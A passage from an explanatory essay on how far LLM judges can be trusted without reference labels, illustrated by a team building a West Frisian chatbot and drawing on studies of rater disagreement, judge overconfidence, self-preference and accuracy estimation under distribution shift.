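| Chen and colleagues' comparison set | How the pair was built | 5,078 | 99.6% |

RewardBench tried to stop judges from succeeding by favouring longer replies, but it overcorrected, and the rule "choose the shorter reply" is right on 59.7% of its pairs. RM-Bench came closest to 50% because it crossed each pair with three levels of style, so style varies among both the better and the worse replies.

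The comparison set shows how severe the problem can be, but the evidence from the public sets is milder, since a judge that matches 85% of MT-Bench's votes has done more than read surface features. MT-Bench also complicates the explanation, because its labels come from people who voted on the replies. Those labels should have been harder to predict than labels built into the pairs, yet they were the easiest to predict among the public sets. Chen and colleagues say they cannot tell whether their definition is incomplete or the voters themselves responded largely to length. They also planned to measure how much a leaky set inflates a judge's apparent accuracy, but they did not carry out the additional human labelling this required.

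Their other experiment suggests what a better development set could contain. It used pairs of sentences that differ by one small edit. Some edits made a scientific claim stronger than its evidence, such as by turning "may improve performance in this basin" into a claim about all basins. Others changed only the wording or the format. Three people decided which edits made a claim go beyond its evidence. Seven language models acted as judges, each with a threshold set so that its verdict stayed the same on at least 90% of the harmless edits. On average, the judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that overstated a claim. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict on 56.1% of those edits. When an edit removed a hedge such as "may", the judges changed their verdict only 21% of the time on average.

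The seven judges were mostly small, inexpensive models, and the experiment tested only one kind of judgment, so stronger judges may do much better. The method would still suit the West Frisian team. A native speaker could put one grammatical error into each of 50 good replies, and the team could see whether the judge's marks change. Circumflexes would no longer help the judge, because both versions of a reply would have nearly the same letters.

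### When the raters disagree

So far, each reply has had one true mark. If the team hires several native speakers who disagree, the usual practice is to take the majority vote as the reference. Resnick and colleagues argue that this is often a mistake. Where disagreement reflects a real difference of opinion, they define a classifier's value as its expected agreement with a randomly chosen rater, and they advise researchers: "average the scores, don't score against the average label".

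The proof compares a classifier that always outputs yes with one that always outputs no, as in this example. Suppose 20% of the replies are acceptable to every speaker, and each of the others is acceptable to 40% of speakers. A judge that accepts everything agrees with a random speaker 52% of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4), and a judge that rejects everything agrees 48% of the time. A panel of three would accept a disputed reply 35.2% of the time, because majority voting amplifies the more common opinion. Against the panel's marks, the accepting judge scores about 48% and the rejecting judge about 52%, so their order reverses. With a very large panel, the accepting judge's score would fall to about 20%.

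Where there is one correct answer and disagreement is only noise, larger panels usually bring scores closer to the truth. Resnick and colleagues calculate that a classifier with 99% accuracy would score about 74% against single raters who err on 20% of positive items and 30% of negative ones, and 88% against the majority of five such raters. Even under these conditions, a larger panel can rank classifiers in the wrong order. In one of their examples, a classifier that is 74% accurate scores higher than one that is 64% accurate when there is one rater (61.52% to 61.44%), but lower when there is a panel of three (63.14% to 63.31%).

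The reversal happens because the raters are noisier on some items than on others. On two-fifths of the items, only 54% of raters give the correct answer, so the better classifier gets little credit for being right about them. Resnick and colleagues acknowledge that the differences are tiny, and detecting the correct order from single raters would take more than a million items. The example therefore gives little reason to prefer one rater to three and more reason to distrust both comparisons, since a real ten-point difference in accuracy almost disappears.

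Their advice on which method to use depends on whether each item has an objectively correct label and whether an error does the same harm on an obvious item as on a borderline one. If both are true and nobody has the correct labels, they find no theoretical justification for any particular panel size, though they consider this combination uncommon. In the West Frisian rubric, whether a reply's code has a syntax error has an objectively correct answer, but speakers may reasonably differ about whether a reply fits their culture, so one panel method may not suit all six criteria.

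### Where references come from

Someone has to decide what the labels mean before anyone can say whether they are correct. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argue that people construct every "ground truth", meaning the data they use as a standard (called references in the preceding sections). The people who make a ground truth choose what to observe, which features to record, which labels to allow and who assigns them, and other choices would have produced a different standard.

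Merging categories can hide which labels were uncertain, as it does in a widely used set of mushroom data. Its labels, "edible" and "poisonous", come from a field guide that also had mushrooms of unknown edibility. The dataset's makers labelled those "poisonous" for safety, but did not record which they were. An evaluator that correctly recognises one of them as edible will be marked wrong, and nobody can now find these cases from the labels. Researchers also merged labels after training a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 kinds of terrain. That model was 74% accurate, and a new one trained on five broader kinds was 92% accurate. Which set of labels is better depends on whether the people choosing a landing site need the finer distinctions.

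Högberg and colleagues pay particular attention to labels from experts. People who use these labels tend to treat the expert as an oracle, who always knows the answer, or as a sensor, which records what is there without adding anything. Both views fit radiology poorly, because experts disagree about the same image and one expert may read it differently on another day. A crowd is not a neutral sensor either. Some 49,000 workers from 167 countries helped label the ImageNet photographs, on the assumption that they would all understand the categories in the same way.

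Högberg and colleagues also respond to the objection that the data sets are simply the best available representations of natural facts. They argue that anyone who makes a data set will find points at which a different choice would have given different labels. They reject the suggestion that more data would solve the problem, because it may improve performance but cannot remove the dependence on such choices. They accept that documenting the choices takes work, but think it necessary for people to use the labels in the right places.

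The examples in *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth* support a narrower claim than the title might suggest. One is a catalogue of fresh impact craters on Mars that counted a crater as fresh only if there were images from before and after the impact. The paper points out that the catalogue probably labelled some craters "not fresh" when they were fresh. This criticism makes sense only if there is a fact about when a crater formed. People may construct a set of references and still get some of the facts wrong. De Wynter's assumption that a true map *f* exists is therefore compatible with most of the paper's claims, provided that somebody has first fixed the rubric.

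Their account does show that testing a judge depends on trusting someone else. When the West Frisian team scores its judge against a native speaker's marks, it has to assume that the speaker, rather than the model, knows the correct labels. This may be a much safer assumption, because she has spoken the language all her life and the team can ask a second speaker to mark the same replies without seeing her marks. But if the two speakers disagree, the team cannot tell who is right by reading the replies itself.

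Some reference labels eventually have a firmer basis than opinion. Resnick and colleagues mention tumours that a biopsy confirms, forecasts that come true or don't, and suspected frauds that investigators look into. The team has such a basis for code but not for grammar, where it can trust its test of the judge only as far as it has reason to trust the speakers.

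## Trusting what the labeller is presumed to know

The West Frisian team presumes that its native speaker knows the correct marks. It could presume the same of its judge and skip the test. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most teams that use LLM judges either treat the judge's labels as ground truth or apply rule-of-thumb corrections, without modelling how often the judge is wrong.

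People who presume that an evaluator knows the labels usually have a reason, such as its credentials, its ability at other tasks, its stated confidence or its explanation. Any of these is evidence if it is more common among evaluators that know the labels than among those that don't.

### Credentials

A licence or degree is evidence of knowledge if the body that grants it turns away people who lack the skill, and if the labelling needs that skill. Growing up speaking West Frisian is a good credential for judging whether a sentence sounds right. It is weaker evidence that someone can judge spelling, since a speaker may never have learned to write the language, and it is no evidence that they can tell whether a reply's code works.

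Even people with the right credentials give different labels. For *GreekBarBench* (2025), a test of legal reasoning, two licensed Greek lawyers graded five models' answers to 87 exam questions. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance), was 0.74. For *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025), analysts with degrees in finance marked 1,200 answers as correct or incorrect, with three analysts marking each answer. Although they had a correct answer to compare with, all three agreed on only 54% of the answers.

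A team can back up credentials with a measurement, but the measurement has to test the claim being made. *Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (2025) had three financial professionals, each with five to ten years of experience, review a tenth of the items that its LLM judges had marked. It reports κ values from 0.64 to 0.84 and concludes that the judges can replicate an expert's audit. But it describes each value as the average pairwise κ across the three experts. If so, the figures measure how well the experts agreed with each other, and the judges could still be wrong.

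Developers often cite models' exam results much as people cite licences. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested three models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. They scored 70 to 74 points on the multiple-choice part, where the examiners expected more than 90%. Another language model graded the exam work, and its grades differed substantially from the examiners'. Three candidates are too few to estimate an error rate, but the result is a reason not to treat knowledge of the rules as proof of skill in grading.

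### General ability

A more common argument is that a model good at many things is probably good at this one too. *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025), for example, used GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 to judge simulated interviews. It cites an earlier finding that GPT-4 agreed with human evaluators of dialogue about 66% of the time. It says the two newer models "could be assumed to perform better given their later release date", but acknowledges that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody has confirmed this.

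A judge's good results on tested tasks are evidence that it knows the correct labels for a new task if models that do well on the tested tasks also tend to do well on the new one. That relationship can be weak. A summary of *Reliability without Validity*, an audit of 21 judges on three benchmarks, reports that a judge's rank could shift by as many as 14 places from one benchmark to another. Some of these shifts may be among judges with nearly equal scores, but a team that picked its judge from one ranking could still choose one that does poorly on the team's own task.

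How well a model grades depends on its instructions as well as its general ability. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), an LLM judge's scores had a correlation of 0.204 with human experts' scores without a rubric and 0.627 with one. Human graders who used the rubric had a correlation of 0.965 with the lead expert. The judge was equally capable in both conditions, so much of the useful knowledge was in the rubric.

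### Questions that the judge cannot answer

Krumdick and colleagues tested whether language models need an answer key to grade questions they can't answer themselves. They used 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench and 160 new questions on business and finance, with reference answers that people had written or corrected. Six models answered all 200 questions, and five of them also acted as judges.

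In one version of the task, the judge saw a correct and an incorrect response to the same question and had to choose the better one. It had either no reference answer, its own answer, or the human-written one. Krumdick and colleagues then separated the questions that the judge had answered correctly from those it had got wrong. The table gives the judges' κ with the human labels:

| Judge | Could answer: no reference | Own answer | Human answer | Could not answer: no reference | Own answer | Human answer |
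|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

If the correct response comes first in half the pairs, chance agreement is 50%, and a κ of 0.78 means that the judge chose correctly 89% of the time. Without a reference answer, GPT-4o's accuracy was therefore about 89% on questions it could answer and 65% on those it couldn't. On the questions it couldn't answer, its accuracy fell to 58% when it consulted its own wrong answer and rose to about 92% when it consulted a human-written one.

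An overall score can hide this weakness. GPT-4o answered 68% of the finance questions correctly, so its good marks on the ones it got right make up most of its average. The weakness shows up on the hard questions, where a team is least able to check the marks itself.

The human-written references helped mainly because they were correct. GPT-4o's answers worked about as well as references once people had confirmed they were right, while a slightly wrong reference could be worse than none. This matters in practice because GPT-4 wrote the original references for those 40 MT-Bench questions, and 15 of them were wrong or inconsistent.

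Krumdick and colleagues conclude that we can be confident in a judge only if it can answer the question itself or has a correct reference. A team with no references can't confirm that the judge can answer a given question, because checking its answer would require knowing the correct one. Newer models can answer many questions that these judges got wrong, but people also use newer models to grade harder work.

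The result may not fully apply to the West Frisian team. Judging grammar differs from solving a finance problem, and people can often recognise a bad sentence in a language they write poorly. The nearest equivalent test would be whether the judge can write good West Frisian, which the team can't assess either.

### Marking its own answers

If the team uses the same model as chatbot and judge, it also faces self-preference, a model's tendency to overrate its own output. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges, on average, accepted their own incorrect responses more often than those of other models. The difference was largest when the judge had no reference or used its own answer as one, and a human-written reference reduced it.

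A judge may accept its own wrong answer because it still holds the same false belief, not because it favours its own work. For example, a model that wrongly believes a lease costs $9,000 a year will write that answer and later accept it. To tell which explanation is right, a researcher could give the judge another model's response containing the same mistake. The judge would be repeating an error if it accepted both responses equally often, and favouring its own work if it accepted only its own. The cause affects the remedy, because switching to a different judge model helps with an error only if the new model doesn't share it.

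### Bad work that every judge accepted

A judge can also seem knowledgeable because it approves of nearly everything. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had language models write feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students. Human experts reviewed the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid. Fourteen models then judged the same feedback. Most accepted more than 96% of the valid items, but they typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid ones.

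Suppose a judge at exactly those limits marks 1,000 pieces of feedback, of which 925 are valid. It accepts 888 of the valid items and about 56 of the 75 invalid ones, so it is correct about 91% of the time, slightly less often than a program that accepts everything, which would be correct 92.5% of the time. When the judge marks feedback as valid, the probability that it is valid rises from 92.5% to only 94%, and about two-thirds of the items it rejects are actually valid.

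The 14 judges unanimously recognised about 58% of the valid items and unanimously missed 26% of the invalid ones. The first figure is not evidence of skill, because 14 programs that accepted everything would have recognised all the valid items. The second is more informative. The experts had found 453 invalid items, so all 14 judges missed roughly 118 of them, and a team that tried every judge would have had no warning about those.

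Jain and colleagues also found that a model's skill at writing feedback was a poor guide to its skill at judging it. They describe Gemini 2.5 Pro as excellent at writing feedback. As a judge, it caught 53.5% of the invalid items, the most of any judge, but accepted 83.8% of the valid ones, the fewest of any judge. The study covers one kind of task. Its prompt warned that the feedback might be invalid but attributed it to a teaching assistant, which may have encouraged the judges to accept it.

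### Language models and native speakers

The closest evidence for the team's grammar criterion comes from minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, with a label marking the acceptable one. Researchers use these pairs to test language models and need native speakers to confirm the labels. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, Tang and Qu (2026) tested whether Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna could do so instead.

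Tang and Qu used 348 English sentence pairs, each judged by about 20 people, and 1,693 Quebec French pairs, each judged by 12 native speakers. They counted a label as rejected if half or fewer of the judges chose the sentence meant to be acceptable. They compared the models with panels of one, three and five people drawn from the same judges, and scored both the models and the panels against the remaining judges.

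When the models had to choose one sentence from each English pair, they agreed with the human majority on 93.7% to 95.3% of pairs, slightly more than a panel of five people did (93.4%). But they caught only 9% to 20% of the labels that people rejected, whereas a single person caught 47%. The high agreement is weak evidence that the models can spot wrong labels, because people rejected just 19 of the 348 labels, and a program that always sided with the label would have agreed with the majority on between 94% and 95% of pairs.

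The models did better in Quebec French, where they caught 38% to 46% of the rejected labels, compared with 50% for one person. They caught more when they rated each sentence separately, but then they also flagged many good pairs. Tang and Qu estimate that no model was worth more than one human judge in either language. With only 19 rejected labels in English, they couldn't show that the best model was worse than a panel of three.

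The models' mistakes also followed a pattern. In one pair, 92% of the Quebec judges preferred a sentence about a painter's *matériaux* to the same sentence with *médiums*, but every model flagged the pair in both formats. Tang and Qu then tested ten smaller language models on the pairs whose labels people supported. Those models scored 18.9 percentage points lower on pairs Gemini had flagged than on pairs it had accepted. Pairs flagged by one person also showed a gap, of 13.7 points, so part of the Gemini gap exists because flagged pairs are hard. A repeat of the experiment in Dutch, with the methods fixed in advance, found a gap of 13.4 points for pairs flagged by Gemini.

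Using Gemini to remove doubtful pairs would make the test easier for other models. Removing the flagged pairs raised the other models' scores by 5.6 points more than removing the same number at random. Tang and Qu suggest that similar training text for the validators and the tested models may explain this, but their data don't establish the cause.

### Trust carried over from English

If current models fail to catch labels that English speakers reject, a team has even less reason to presume that they know West Frisian. Yet researchers have often relied on checks in English when using a judge in another language. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys 33 papers in which a language model judged text in multilingual or low-resource settings. Of these, 23 compared the judge with human or other reference labels in at least one language, two checked only its consistency,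 and eight didn't evaluate it directly.

Checking a judge in one language can leave it untested in others. The survey describes a dialogue judge that Mendonca and colleagues built for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese but compared with human ratings only in English. Boughorbel and Hawasly translated an English question set into Arabic and kept the same judge, basing their claim that it was reliable on the English results.

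Three of the eight papers without a direct check judged text in low-resource languages. Duwal and colleagues used GPT-4o as the only judge of Nepali text and justified the choice by citing earlier work on the model's multilingual coverage. Thakur and colleagues used a judge's preferences as reference labels in 18 languages, including Telugu and Yorùbá. Okewunmi and colleagues had three models score answers in Yorùbá, and no humans evaluated the scores.

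These researchers could extend their trust in the judges from English to West Frisian only if the judges were about equally good in both languages. The survey cites evidence against this. Fu and Liu found that judges' verdicts were only weakly consistent across 25 languages, especially in low-resource ones, and that neither larger models nor multilingual training directly solved the problem. Hada and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to give higher scores where people disagreed, particularly in lower-resource languages and those with non-Latin scripts. If the West Frisian judge has the same tendency, it passes too many replies.

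The survey covers only papers in one archive up to November 2025, so practice may have improved since. It recommends comparing the judge's answers with people's answers in the target language, at least on a small sample, and recording those people's language skills and subject knowledge as well as their academic status.

### Stated confidence

The team could ask its judge how sure it is of each mark. An evaluator is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 90% of the marks it gives with 90% confidence are right. Researchers often measure departures from this by sorting marks into groups with similar confidence:

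expected calibration error = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *n*) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

Here *n*ᵦ is the number of marks in group *b*, and *n* is the total. If a judge gives every mark with 95% confidence and is right 60% of the time, the error is 35 percentage points.

*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 mostly reported confidence of 90% to 100%, but their accuracy was well below that. GPT-4o's calibration error ranged from 39 to 47 points, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. Mistral-Nemo's ranged from 65 to 74.

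An overconfident judge's stated confidence can still be useful if it is lower when the judge is wrong. Suppose the judge states at least 90% confidence for 95% of its correct marks and 85% of its incorrect ones. High confidence then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.1 and raises the probability that a mark is correct from 76% to 78%. If the judge instead stated such confidence for only 20% of its incorrect marks, the probability would rise to about 94%. The team can't tell which case applies without establishing whether some of the marks are correct.

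Researchers can correct a judge's confidence by comparing it with known results. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) points out that a calibrated judge lets a team send uncertain items to people and accept the judge's verdicts on the rest. But the correction may fit only the task it came from. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (September 2026) noted that the earlier studies it reviewed had not tested whether a correction fitted on one task carries over to another. Unless a team has reason to think its correction carries over, fitting it on English questions doesn't tell the team how far to trust the judge's confidence on West Frisian ones.

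### Written explanations

An explanation is evidence that an evaluator knows the correct label to the extent that an evaluator without the relevant knowledge would have trouble producing it. One of the faulty MT-Bench references is a fluent explanation of a wrong answer. The question asked for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3), which is 3. GPT-4 wrote out the correct formula, but got one sign wrong and arrived at an area of 0. It then explained this by saying that the three points lie on a line.

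A reader can catch this error by redoing the arithmetic or drawing the points. The steps are useful because they can be checked, and their fluency adds nothing. Similarly, if the judge rejects a reply for using the Dutch word *niet* where West Frisian has *net*, the team can look up both words. If the judge writes that the grammar is "natural and idiomatic", the team learns nothing beyond what it already knew from the mark.

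Explanations are more useful for rejections than for acceptances. A judge can justify a rejection by pointing to an error, but to justify an acceptance it has to claim that there are no errors, which nobody can confirm without reading the whole reply as an expert would. Jain and colleagues required their judges to write an analysis of each piece of feedback, but the judges still accepted most of the invalid feedback.

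An explanation can also be wrong about text the judge has been given. When Krumdick and colleagues supplied deliberately wrong references, judges sometimes accepted responses that contradicted them. Most of these cases were reasoning errors, such as claiming that the reference and the response agreed when they didn't. Even a correct explanation may not be the reason for the mark. The team could test this by fixing the error the judge named and seeing whether the mark changes.

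### When presuming knowledge is reasonable

The presumption that an evaluator knows the correct labels sometimes rests on a real track record. Few patients test their doctor, because medical schools and earlier patients have already done so. Suppose other teams had tried the same judge and prompt in 20 minority languages and found it at least 85% accurate in 18 of them. The West Frisian team would then have good evidence about its judge without having tested it, but only if the earlier tests used sound references, the teams also published their failures, and West Frisian is not unusually hard for the model. De Wynter's comparison of GPT-4.1 with native speakers is the closest thing to such a record, and the 76% agreement it found is too low to justify skipping the test.

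A judge may also need little knowledge because experts have put theirs into the rubric. In *ICBCBench* (2026), experts wrote detailed rubrics for financial reports, and LLM judges agreed with human experts on 72.9% of comparisons between reports, more often than the experts agreed with one another. These comparisons came from a subset of the data, filtered because inconsistent human grades could unfairly penalise the judges, so agreement on the full set may be lower. This defence requires a rubric specific enough to replace expertise. The team's criterion "its grammar and spelling are good" is not specific enough, because it leaves all the knowledge of grammar to the judge.

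Finally, some tasks are so easy that a test is unlikely to change anyone's mind. If there is a 2% chance that the judge is bad at a task, and finding out would save the team €5,000, a perfect test is worth at most €100. This argument holds only if the team has some basis for the 2% and the cost of undetected errors is small enough. Both are plausible for a criterion such as whether a reply breaks off before the end, which most language models can probably judge. But the team could test that criterion in a few minutes by cutting some complete replies short, so presuming the answer would save very little. Testing the judge on grammar costs much more because it requires a West Frisian speaker, but the team also has far less basis for putting that risk at 2%.

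## Why both routes fail without references, and whether they are the only two

The case against trusting the West Frisian team's judge has four premises:

1. People need evidence that bears on a task before they can trust an evaluator on it.
2. Testing supplies such evidence only if the task has references.
3. Presuming that the evaluator knows the labels supplies none.
4. Nothing else supplies any.

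If all four premises are true, nobody has grounds to trust an evaluator on a task without references. De Wynter (2025), in *Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators*, argues for the second and third but rejects the fourth, because he thinks a formal proof can establish trust without references.

In premise 1, "bears on" could mean "is relevant to" or "comes from". If it means "is relevant to", few people would deny the premise, but premise 2 becomes doubtful, since a test on Dutch replies may be relevant to West Frisian ones. Premise 2 is safe if it means "comes from", but then premise 1 rules out too much evidence, such as a surgeon's record at her last hospital when judging her work at a new one. "Is relevant to" is the more sensible reading, so premise 2 needs the most defending.

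Premise 3 is true of a presumption made without a good reason. When somebody has a good reason, such as other teams' tests of the same judge in other minority languages, the evidence comes from those tests. This also uses one task's references to learn about another.

### Formal proof

A formal proof works for some evaluators. If the task is to label strings by whether they have an even number of zeros, a programmer can read a short program and prove that it labels every string correctly, including strings that nobody has tried. The proof requires no labelled strings, but it does require an exact definition of the correct label and a program whose steps a person can follow. The West Frisian team has neither. Its rubric requires good grammar without defining it, and nobody can prove from a large language model's parameters that it will mark every reply correctly.

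De Wynter's own proof shows that, in a procedure for questioning evaluators, an evaluator that doesn't know the labels is unlikely to keep passing the verifier's challenges. The team would still have to run the challenges and see whether its judge passes. Its evidence would therefore be an observation, and the team would use the proof to work out how strongly that observation supports the claim that the judge knows the labels.

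The proof also depends on the rubric and the aggregator. If users don't know the real ones, de Wynter lets them substitute their own, but warns that the guarantee then holds only relative to the substitutes. A team with a poor rubric could have a valid proof about the wrong property.

Premise 4 is therefore too strong, at least for tasks with exact definitions. Agreement between independent evaluators may be another exception.

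### Five ways to lack references

References may be missing because of cost or because the problem is unusual, and de Wynter's July note adds that perhaps nobody can know the true answer. Premise 2 is much more plausible in some of these situations than in others:

| Why there are no references | Example | Does this rule out testing? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has collected them | Marks for West Frisian replies | Only until somebody collects some |
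| They cost too much | A biopsy for every patient with a clear scan | It rules out a large test, but perhaps not a small one |
| Experts disagree | Radiologists who read the same scan differently | No, but a test shows only how far the evaluator agrees with a given expert |
| Events have not settled the matter | Whether this year's borrowers will repay a five-year loan | For this year's loans, but not for old ones |
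| Nobody can work out the answer | Whether a translation of Linear A, an undeciphered ancient script, is right | Yes, unless people can check an answer that they couldn't find |

The West Frisian team is in the first situation. The annotators in de Wynter's study earned at least $28.70 an hour. At that rate, 100 marks from a native speaker would cost about $144 in wages if each reply took three minutes, before any agency's fee. For this team, premise 2 is mainly a reason to pay for those marks.

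When radiologists disagree, a hospital can test an evaluator against each of them separately, but it can't report a single accuracy figure until it decides which readings to treat as correct.

A bank that wants to predict repayment can test its evaluator on loans from five years ago. This works if the signs of a bad loan are still the same, which may not be true after a recession or a change in lending rules.

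The last situation is the most favourable to premise 2, but even there people can sometimes check an answer they couldn't find. Few people could find the prime factors of a 20-digit number by hand, but anyone with a computer can check proposed factors by multiplying them. No such check exists for Linear A. Scholars could test the evaluator on Linear B, a related script that they can read, but they would have to assume that the evaluator's skill carries over to an unknown language.

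### Two labellings that agree on every tested item

Suppose the West Frisian team has 500 Dutch replies with reliable references, and its judge agrees with the references on 90% of the replies. The languages are closely related, and the chatbot and rubric are otherwise the same. If judges that do well in Dutch are more likely to do well in West Frisian, the score is evidence about West Frisian, and premise 2 is false as it stands. But the score doesn't determine how accurate the judge is in West Frisian, which the team also wants to know.

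To see why, call the tested replies *S* and the new ones *T*, and keep the judge's marks *E* fixed. Now define two possible labellings:

*f*₁(*x*) = the reference if *x* is in *S*, and *E*(*x*) if *x* is in *T*

*f*₂(*x*) = the reference if *x* is in *S*, and 1 − *E*(*x*) if *x* is in *T*

The labellings agree on every tested reply, so the judge scores 90% on the test under both. They disagree on every new reply, where the judge's accuracy is 100% if *f*₁ is the true labelling and 0% if *f*₂ is. Flipping only some of the new labels gives accuracies in between. The team would see the same references, replies and marks in every case, so it cannot determine the judge's accuracy on the new replies from its data.

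A simple mistake could have the same effect as the second labelling, even though that labelling looks contrived. Suppose the chatbot answers every West Frisian customer in either good West Frisian or good Dutch. One judge accepts replies in the customer's language, while another accepts replies in good Dutch. Both give the same mark to every reply to a Dutch customer, but opposite marks to every reply to a West Frisian one. A Dutch speaker could tell which judge the team has by reading a few of the accepted replies. She would provide information about the new replies that the Dutch test could not.

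Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove a more general result. They consider someone who knows exactly how items and labels are distributed in the tested population and how often each item occurs in the new one. If the evaluator could be any function, this person can identify its accuracy on the new items only when assumptions about the shift determine the probability of each label for each new item. Those probabilities are also enough to label the items as well as possible, so estimating the accuracy is in general as hard as finding the best labelling rule.

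*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* contains a similar proof about a judge's confidence. The proof compares two worlds in which the new items look identical, but the answers are correct 25% of the time in one and 75% in the other. Any method that uses only old labels and unlabelled new items must produce the same confidence in both worlds, so it is wrong by at least 25 percentage points in one of them.

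Random sampling protects an ordinary test from the same construction. Suppose a native speaker marks 100 of 1,000 West Frisian replies. Two labellings could agree on those 100 and disagree on the other 900. But if the judge were wrong about 900 of the replies, a random 100 would contain about 90 errors, and the chance of it containing none would be negligible. The team can rely on this without knowing any labels because it drew the sample itself. The Dutch replies aren't a random sample of the West Frisian ones, so the team needs an assumption to connect them.

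### What an assumption about the shift can buy

One option is to assume covariate shift, which means that the mix of items changes but each kind of item keeps the same probability of each label. The team can then reweight its old test results:

accuracy on new items = average over tested items of *w*(*x*) × (1 if *E*(*x*) is correct, 0 if not)

where *w*(*x*) is how common *x* is among the new items divided by how common it is among the tested ones. Suppose 80% of the test replies answered exam questions, on which the judge was 95% accurate, and 20% answered travel questions, on which it was 70% accurate. Its overall score was 90%. If 90% of customers ask about travel, the weights are 0.125 for exams and 4.5 for travel, and the estimated accuracy falls to 72.5%. No weight can help with a kind of question that the test left out.

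A different assumption, label shift, is that the proportion of good replies changes, but good replies still look like the old good ones and bad replies like the old bad ones. Suppose the judge accepted 450 of 500 good replies and 100 of 500 bad ones in an old test, and now accepts 870 of 1,000 new replies. If a given mark is as likely to be right as before, about 73% of the new replies are good and the judge is about 83% accurate. If the judge instead still accepts 90% of good replies and 20% of bad ones, as label shift implies, about 96% are good and the judge is about 90% accurate. The marks don't show which assumption is true. Garg and colleagues give an example in which the two assumptions imply different error rates for every classifier, so no method can be right under both.

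The paper's own method, average thresholded confidence, sets a threshold on the classifier's confidence so that the share of tested items above it equals the measured accuracy. The share of new items above that threshold is then the estimated accuracy on those items. If a judge is 90% accurate on the tested items and 90% of its marks on them have confidence above 0.83, the threshold is 0.83. If 78% of its marks on new items exceed 0.83, its estimated accuracy on them is 78%. The method assumes that, on new items, the share of marks above the threshold still equals the share that are correct.

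In 2022, the method's estimates were typically two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods, and their average error was often below five percentage points. The errors were larger when the new images showed kinds of object that were missing from the training data but belonged to the same broad categories. On one set of living things, the average error rose from about 4 points for familiar kinds to 11 for new ones, and on a set of non-living things it reached 18 points for new kinds. A language that was rare in the judge's training data may resemble these harder cases.

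Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, used many neural networks at once. Researchers had already found that networks' accuracies on old and new data often fall along a line:

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = *a* × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + *b*

where Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a bell curve. Finding *a* and *b* directly takes labels for the new data. Baek and colleagues found that the rate at which pairs of networks agree often follows nearly the same line, and computing that rate takes no labels. On a newly collected version of a standard image set, the agreement line had *a* = 0.857 and *b* = −0.205, so a network with 90% accuracy on the old images should have about 81.4% on the new ones. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 80.6%.

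Baek and colleagues' best method had an average error of about two points or less on most of the data sets where the line held, and about five points on two where it didn't. On those two sets, average thresholded confidence was off by about 12 points. A user can check without labels whether the agreement rates fall on a line. But the reason to expect the accuracies to follow the same line is that they did so on data sets with labels. Baek and colleagues do not claim that the pattern is universal.

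### Where these methods stand in 2025 and 2026

Later work has improved some estimates but still needs an assumption. *ALSA* (2025) reports an average error of 0.61 points for one version of its method on an image set, compared with 4.59 for the older average thresholded confidence method. On a set of corrupted images, average thresholded confidence did better, with an error of 2.28 against 4.18 for the better version of ALSA.

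The line can also mislead. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) trained networks on digits whose colour was a clue to their label, with some of the labels wrong. When the networks also fitted the wrong labels, those that did better on the old data tended to do worse on new data in which colour was a weaker clue. For large pretrained models, *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) found that adapting copies of one model reliably produced the agreement pattern only if the copies started with different random final layers. Combining models with different pretraining could also work. A team with access to only one commercial judge cannot do either.

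An estimate can still be useful when its usual justification fails. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested a method that estimates accuracy from agreement between networks and requires their confidence to match their accuracy. On two shifted image sets, confidence was far from accuracy, yet the method's estimates had rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.98 with the true accuracies. This is good evidence that the method can rank results, but not that its estimates are accurate.

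Some recent methods bring in outside information. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) criticises earlier estimators for relying only on the model under test, whose biases can grow under a shift, and adds a second model for guidance. The user then needs a reason to trust the second model on the new data. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) trains a program to predict other models' accuracy, but the training requires labelled data sets. In learning theory, *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) likewise notes that a standard measure of how well one rule could fit both old and new labels cannot generally be estimated without new labels.

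For LLM judges, a common approach is to measure the error rates once and use them to correct later results. The formula is the one behind the 96% figure in the label-shift example:

share of good items = (share accepted + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

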